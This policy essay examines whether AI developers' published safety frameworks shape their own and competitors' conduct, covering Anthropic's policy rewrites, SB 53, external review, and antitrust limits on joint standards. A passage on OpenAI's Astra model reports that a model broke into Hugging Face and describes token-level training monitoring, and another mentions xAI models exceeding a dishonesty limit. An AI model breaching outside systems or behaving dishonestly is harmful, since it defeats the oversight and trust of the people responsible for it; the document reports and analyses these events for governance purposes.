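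Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how long a reversal takes. Karnofsky began pushing for a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2025, a year before the new version took effect. He calls the process long and effortful, and rejects the idea that the company can revise its policy at any time. Correcting a single public criterion can be fairly quick, however. After the rewrite, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in less than five months.

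The law can also discourage companies from tightening published criteria. SB 53 holds large AI developers to the frameworks they publish, so each demanding promise a company adds is another way it could break the law. Making the promise only internally may not remove that risk, though. If California wins its claim that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, companies will have less legal reason to prefer a strict private rule to a strict public one.

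### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to outside review only for heavily redacted Risk Reports on its most capable models, but it started these reviews much earlier than that commitment required. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic wanted regular reviews as soon as possible and that a review of its first report was already under way. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that by October METR had questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

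Karnofsky explains that external review is both high-stakes and experimental. Anthropic wants the reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public, but no established organisations or procedures existed for this kind of work. If it had promised a review of every report, it might have found no suitable reviewer and had to break the promise or hire an unsuitable one. Karnofsky hoped that a commitment that took effect later would push staff to gain experience in the meantime and show potential reviewers there would be demand for their work.

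Anthropic promised less than it was doing because it feared regretting a stronger promise, which is close to what the argument for internal criteria predicts. But Karnofsky also says that the threshold should ideally have been lower, and that the company set it where it did partly because it had run out of time to refine it. A shortage of qualified reviewers would have been a problem for a private rule too, although managers could have waived it more easily.

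The gap matters because Anthropic could stop its voluntary reviews without breaking its policy, unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for a review. The gap may have narrowed. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part is the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must now get an outside review of any heavily redacted report on a model that meets the threshold.

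Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar sequence with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with them, and he presents this and other voluntary measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic had already publicly committed to the evaluators in an earlier essay by Amodei. But an essay has no changelog or procedure for changing it, and a commitment made in one is easier to abandon than a rule that needs the board's approval to change.

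### The deterrent to loosening

The best inside evidence that publication discourages loosening is Karnofsky's account of staff reminding one another that they would have to publicly explain changes to the weapons safeguards. They did this, for example, when they considered exempting a customer from the classifiers. Karnofsky liked this because it discouraged changes that would increase risk but still allowed them when there was a good reason.

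Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires the company to either follow the safeguards as described in its Risk Reports or report noteworthy departures from them. The company must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It says it will try not to replace a Roadmap goal with an easier one simply because it failed to reach the original.

A duty to explain changes burdens a company mainly when it loosens a rule, because a stronger safeguard is easy to defend. A penalty for breaking any published promise, however, also gives the company a reason to promise less in the first place.

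It is hard to tell how much loosening this has prevented, because a proposal that staff drop after a short conversation leaves no public trace, and Karnofsky gives no example of one. Loosening that did happen is easier to count. For instance, after missing a testing deadline in 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may well be true, in which case the original rule was a strict criterion that proved mistaken. The episode also shows that a company can openly relax a public rule soon after missing it.

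Competition mostly pushes developers to loosen their criteria, so a deterrent to loosening should matter more often than a deterrent to tightening. Publicity is a limited deterrent, however, since the pause promise was public and was dropped anyway. If publicity is part of why the rewrite took a year, it delayed the loosening somewhat, but Karnofsky regards much of that time as wasted on requirements that distorted the company's work.

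### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would require developers to keep the commitments in their frameworks or pay penalties. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what developers were already doing. A reader might have expected the company to submit that policy as its framework under the law.

Anthropic instead wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

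| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Written to satisfy SB 53 and other laws | Voluntary |
| Meaning of catastrophic risk | Follows legal definitions where these set specific thresholds | Threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, among others |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in important settings; automated research |
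| Safeguards | Describes an approach for each level of risk, without binding safeguards, according to Gallagher | Promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons |
| Models used inside the company | No binding provisions, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode | Public risk analysis if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models |

The legal document therefore covers some risks that the voluntary one has no threshold for, including cyberattacks. But critics say it commits the company to much less. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, calls this a "dual-track system" of detailed commitments with no legal force and a vague document that is legally binding. Calvin made a similar complaint in October 2026, listing the framework among nine of Anthropic's actions that troubled him.

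Amodei replied to Calvin at length and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended both the framework and the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, which makes it harder to see the company as simply avoiding regulation.

Having two documents is defensible because the Responsible Scaling Policy mainly addresses much larger disasters than the smallest that SB 53 counts as catastrophic. A company subject to several laws may also want one document that lawyers can update without reopening its whole safety policy. But different definitions don't explain why the legal document had to be less specific about safeguards, since Anthropic could have described its existing protections against biological weapons in both.

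Anthropic may have left the promise to pause out of the framework because its commitment to that promise was already weak, rather than because of liability, the obvious explanation. When the company published the framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the promise, but Karnofsky had been pushing for ten months to rewrite the policy. Anthropic would have had little reason to put a promise in a legal document if it might soon withdraw it.

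Either way, SB 53 protected less than Anthropic had suggested. When it announced the framework, the company said the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later it openly gave up the promise to pause, but the law did not require it to be open about this.

### Developers that did tighten

Anthropic has made its public criteria stricter several times, often while relaxing something else.

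| Date | What became stricter | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A new threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI development | Tests became less frequent, and the policy less specific about how to run them |
| March 2025 | A new threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| April 2026 | The Trust gained the power to demand external reviews and approve reviewers | No comparable loosening |
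| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a Risk Report | Fewer employees receive the full report |

Anthropic also added a public criterion outside the policy. By the time it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it found it difficult to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier public threshold for automated research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

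These changes mostly added thresholds, reports or reviewers. None lowered a numerical limit as the robotaxi company wants to, so none showed that an earlier model would have failed a newer test. Some also committed Anthropic to very little. For example, Anthropic noted that its previous Risk Report already met the new rule on redactions. Anthropic may find a promise easier to make after trying the practice, which would help explain why it carried out external reviews before making promises about them.

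There is little evidence that critics treated the stricter rules as an admission. Calvin's nine complaints cover the past year and include dropped promises and a weak legal framework, but no case in which Anthropic strengthened a criterion. However, one would expect this from someone who wants stronger safety rules. When a company tightens its criteria, it fears the reactions of plaintiffs, regulators and nervous customers, which are harder to observe.

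Robotaxi companies offer few direct tests because they rarely publish thresholds that they could then tighten. The closest case is from 2026, when Waymo plainly admitted a problem by filing a safety recall over its cars' behaviour in freeway construction zones. It still expanded its service later that year, which suggests that a company can survive admitting a flaw in its earlier deployment. But federal law requires recalls, so the episode is weaker evidence of whether companies will volunteer such admissions.

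The claim that publication discourages tightening therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on Karnofsky's account of external review. Nobody has shown that a developer kept a public criterion lenient when it would have tightened a private one. Such a case would be hard for outsiders to find.

### Revision logs and provisional criteria

A developer can make tightening less awkward by keeping a dated log that gives the reason for each change. If the robotaxi company writes that it lowered its limit because new data showed more rear-end crashes behind stopped cars, readers can judge whether it should have known this earlier. The developer should also record whether each change makes the rule stricter, looser or a mix of both, and whether the company already meets the new version.

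Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of matching its bug bounty participants by January 2027, and reported reaching it in October. Readers can check that Anthropic did not quietly make the goal easier in between.

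The explanations in the policy's own changelog are less even in length. The 2024 revision has more than a page, while the February 2026 rewrite, which removed the promise to pause, has two sentences and a link to the reasons. A log is most useful if readers can find the largest changes in it without following a link that may later break.

Developers can also publish a new criterion as provisional. Waymo tries out new criteria internally before relying on them, and a developer could do the same in public. In October 2024 Anthropic published "non-binding descriptions" of the safeguards it planned for more dangerous models, seven months before it put such safeguards in place. Outsiders could comment on the plan, and Anthropic could change it without breaking a promise.

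If the robotaxi company tried the lower limit for three months, a mistake would cost at most $3 million. With the earlier figures, the expected gain from tightening would then be $1.8 million, so the company should go ahead. The danger is that it will leave every difficult criterion provisional forever, so it should announce an end date for the trial, after which it will either make the criterion binding or explain why not. Anthropic could have handled external review this way, by promising to seek a review of every report for a year and to say publicly if it could not find a suitable reviewer.

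### Rule 407

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars lawyers from using a safety measure taken after an injury, which would have made that injury less likely, to prove that a defendant was negligent, that a product was defective or that it needed a warning. The rule exists partly because people might otherwise put off making things safer after an accident.

Suppose a robotaxi stops on a freeway in March and causes a crash, and in April the company lowers its limit from five stops to three. If the victim sues for negligence in federal court, the victim's lawyers generally can't argue that the new limit proves the old one was careless. This partly addresses the fear that tightening a limit will be treated as an admission of fault.

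The rule does not protect a change made before the injury. If the company had announced the stricter limit in February and planned to apply it in April, the victim's lawyers could try to use the announcement to show that the company knew about the danger. They could also use a change made after the injury for other purposes. For example, if the company argued that a limit of three was not feasible, they could point out that it had since adopted that limit.

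The reasons for a change may have less protection than the change itself. Several federal appeals courts have allowed evidence from companies' post-accident investigations, because an investigation doesn't by itself make anything safer. A detailed revision log could therefore give a plaintiff useful evidence even if the court excluded the new limit. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to publish the limit without the reasons, which would make the log much less useful to everyone else.

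State courts follow their own rules. California's version covers negligence claims. In a 1974 case about a vehicle's gearbox, the state's supreme court decided that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims for defective products, where the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Someone injured by a robotaxi in San Francisco might be able to use a later improvement as evidence that the original design was defective.

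Rule 407 also has no effect outside the courtroom. Reporters can write that a company has admitted its old limit was too lenient, customers can leave, and regulators can ask questions. The rule does not help with the liability that SB 53 creates either, because that liability comes from breaking the new promise, not from what the new promise implies about the old one.

A legislature could fill some of these gaps. It could specify that neither strengthening a published framework nor the reasons published for doing so count as evidence that the earlier version was inadequate. It could also delay penalties for violating a new criterion by a few months, as long as the developer still met its previous one. Developers would then have less to fear from trying a stricter rule, but would still have to explain any decision to relax it.

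## Whether one developer's published criteria shape those of others

A developer that publishes its criteria may also change what its competitors do. If the robotaxi company announces its limit of five unjustified stops, a rival can adopt the same limit or advertise a stricter one. Engineers at the rival can ask why their own company has no limit. A city can compare the two companies before it lets either one serve the airport, and a legislature can make every operator publish a limit. These effects could make publication worthwhile even for a developer that would follow its criteria without publishing them.

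But the rival may have planned to allow only two stops, and may learn from the announcement that the public will put up with five.

### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. METR, which had proposed such frameworks, compared three of them in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025.

Governments did much to bring about this growth. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025).

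All twelve companies in METR's count had made the Seoul promise. Six others that made it (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had not published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. If developers readily copied one another, at least a few companies that had made no promise to governments would probably have published frameworks too.

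The early publishers still mattered because they gave governments something specific to ask for. California made publication a legal duty about two years after Anthropic began the practice, and New York and the EU have also built on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to explain how the company complies with the California and EU rules, credits METR's original proposal. There is much less evidence that customers or employees have used the frameworks to choose between companies.

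### What the frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provisions for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
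| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Every policy in METR's 2024 comparison had capability thresholds, but by the end of 2025 three policies, those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, did not. As the idea spread, fewer companies adopted conditions that could require them to stop than promised some kind of oversight.

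The thresholds that companies do publish are often similar. Several developers worry about a model that would let a beginner make a biological weapon.

| Company | Threshold or limit in METR's comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training |
| OpenAI | It gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with having no generative AI |
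| G42 | It enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon |
| Microsoft | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to someone of medium skill with a known one |
| xAI | It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry |

Of the thresholds compared here, only xAI's was a number, and xAI removed it in 2026. Microsoft says it prefers thresholds described in words because they are more flexible while the science is still developing. But two companies could test the same model, get the same results and disagree about whether the help it gave was "meaningful".

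They could also disagree because they compare the model with different baselines. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with a competitor's current model and 30% with a new one. The success rate with the new model is three times the 2021 rate, but only a fifth higher than the rate with the competitor's model. A fixed baseline such as OpenAI's prevents a model from looking harmless merely because another company has released one nearly as dangerous.

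Under the EU's code, levels of risk should be measurable, and OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses "measurable thresholds" for cyberattacks. But the highest level repeats the wording of OpenAI's older "Critical" threshold, and experts couldn't agree on how to apply that threshold to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also runs preliminary tests and sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new level. The framework doesn't give these scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment".

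In 2025 OpenAI moved mass persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, but the law brought the topic back. The EU's code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and the new framework covers it. However, OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and gives no levels for it.

### Whether conduct changed too

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in 2026 is the best evidence that the spread of frameworks affected developers' actions as well as their documents. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities and that it was pausing some work, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began checking every token, or fragment of text, that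 its most capable models processed during such training, to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that this checking needs about 20% more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold.

The monitoring took a fifth more computing, a substantial increase, and OpenAI accepted it before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold. But one of its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and that alone might have persuaded the company to slow down. OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, so a published framework had not been enough to get the safeguard in place before the attack.

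Other evidence is mixed. Some of Anthropic's competitors built classifiers like the ones it uses to block help with weapons, but they faced the same danger and might have built them anyway. xAI adopted a similar framework, then released models that exceeded the framework's limit on dishonesty. For most companies, no model is publicly known to have triggered the conditions for halting, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies would honour those conditions.

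### Shared standards for automated vehicles

Automated vehicle companies have shared the structure of their safety arguments more readily than the values in them. Aurora published the framework for its safety case, and Gatik, which runs trucks on short routes between warehouses and shops, published a framework for assessing its own safety case. In 2025, Waymo published its twelve criteria, which it hoped would "help guide broader industry practices and regulatory frameworks". It also said that the industry still had no consensus on how to show that a vehicle was ready.

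The resemblance between these companies may come more from a standard than from imitation. UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should address. It lets each company choose its own safety targets, so two companies can both follow the standard even if one accepts twice as many crashes as the other.

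None of these publications has led to a common passing score. One obstacle, as Favarò and colleagues recognised, is agreeing on what to measure. If a driverless truck averages 60 miles an hour, a robotaxi averages 15, and each makes one unjustified stop per 1,000 hours, the truck makes about 1.7 stops per 100,000 miles and the robotaxi about 6.7. A shared limit per mile would be easier for the truck to meet, while a shared limit per hour would be equally easy for both, even though a stop on a freeway is more dangerous.

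Favarò and colleagues also let other companies depart from Waymo's criteria if they can justify it or show that a different measure is equivalent. That makes the criteria easier to adopt but the results harder to compare. The most comparable public data on robotaxis are their crash reports, which companies file because NHTSA requires it.

### Learning how little is enough

Suppose five robotaxi companies would privately choose limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 stops, an average of 3.8. One of them publishes a limit of 5 and nobody objects. If publicity only embarrasses the most lenient company into matching it, the average falls to 3.2. If the three strictest companies also relax their limits to 5, the average rises to 5. If the company with a limit of 2 had published first and everyone had copied it, the average would have been 2. The effect of publication therefore depends on who publishes first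 and whether strict companies feel free to relax their limits.

Some AI developers' frameworks allow them to change their own requirements in response to competitors. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that if a competitor releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this clause. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase them overall. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but it still used the 2025 version to assess Astra in September.

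Relaxing safeguards under the clause makes sense if attackers who can't get help from OpenAI will simply get it from the competitor, but less sense if a second weak model gives them another chance. Suppose the competitor's safeguards fail against 10% of attackers and OpenAI's against 1%. If these failures are independent, about 11% of attackers who try both models will succeed. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until they fail against 9%, they are still more protective than the competitor's, but about 18% of attackers will succeed. If OpenAI's safeguards fail only against attackers who could already beat the competitor's, the total stays at 10%. OpenAI would have to find out how much the failures overlap, and it has a commercial interest in concluding that they overlap heavily.

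Under a related provision, in the version METR quotes, Google DeepMind can judge its security for a dangerous model acceptable if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar abilities. A competitor's poor security could therefore help to justify poor security at Google.

Under Anthropic's current policy, its promises to delay depend on what competitors do. When it is clearly ahead, it promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Its promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models are careful, so one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of showing that it was safe, the chance that all five did would be only about one in three.

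Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to implement, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Supporters of publication hope for this kind of copying. It can happen only if competitors reveal enough for Anthropic to recognise a better safeguard, so a developer that keeps its methods internal gives Anthropic less reason to improve.

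### Whether Anthropic's change signalled retreat

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Critics worried that other companies would follow, because Anthropic had published the first framework and made some of the strongest promises. A company that had never wanted to pause could now cite Anthropic's argument that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

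xAI removed its numerical limits four months later, and OpenAI announced its own rewrite two months after that. The timing fits the critics' prediction, but it doesn't show that either company was following Anthropic. OpenAI's explanation was that most of its framework dated from 2023 and no longer suited its systems. In the same month, it slowed Astra because of a threshold in that framework. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it already had in place.

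The promise to pause may never have spread widely enough to become a trend that Anthropic could reverse. Anthropic's policy still contained the promise when California's legislators made the practice of publishing frameworks compulsory, but they left this promise, the most demanding commitment, voluntary.

### From publishing to agreeing

By late 2026 some leading developers wanted common standards, not only imitation of one another's practices. On 14 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had begun writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable, and that he hoped competitors would do the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body, according to 李's *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准* (2026), a Chinese article citing The Information. A week after Altman's statement, OpenAI's *Building standards for the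 next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining collective action by developers with government intervention to control the pace of development.

OpenAI went further on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, partly to give developers a common yardstick. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the first limit or the evidence a developer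 would need to pass it.

An agreement between developers could assure each one that its competitors had accepted the same delay, which publication can't do, but it could also break antitrust law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that publishes its own criterion has not made an agreement with a competitor, even if the competitor copies it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough to sustain a lawsuit.

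If two robotaxi companies agree that neither will carry riders on freeways before spring, they are restricting what customers can buy, and good intentions may not protect them under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable.

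A company that publishes a threshold only for its own models is in a much safer legal position, but conditional promises are less clear-cut. A plaintiff could describe Anthropic's offer to delay if its competitors are equally careful as an invitation to slow down together. Anthropic could reply that it decides alone, using whatever evidence it has, and asks for nothing in return. A criterion that doesn't mention competitors would avoid this argument, but Anthropic would lose the protection against falling behind that it wanted.

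Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance on which agreements they would allow. For example, they could let robotaxi companies agree on how to count unjustified stops, as long as each company decides for itself how many to accept and when to expand.
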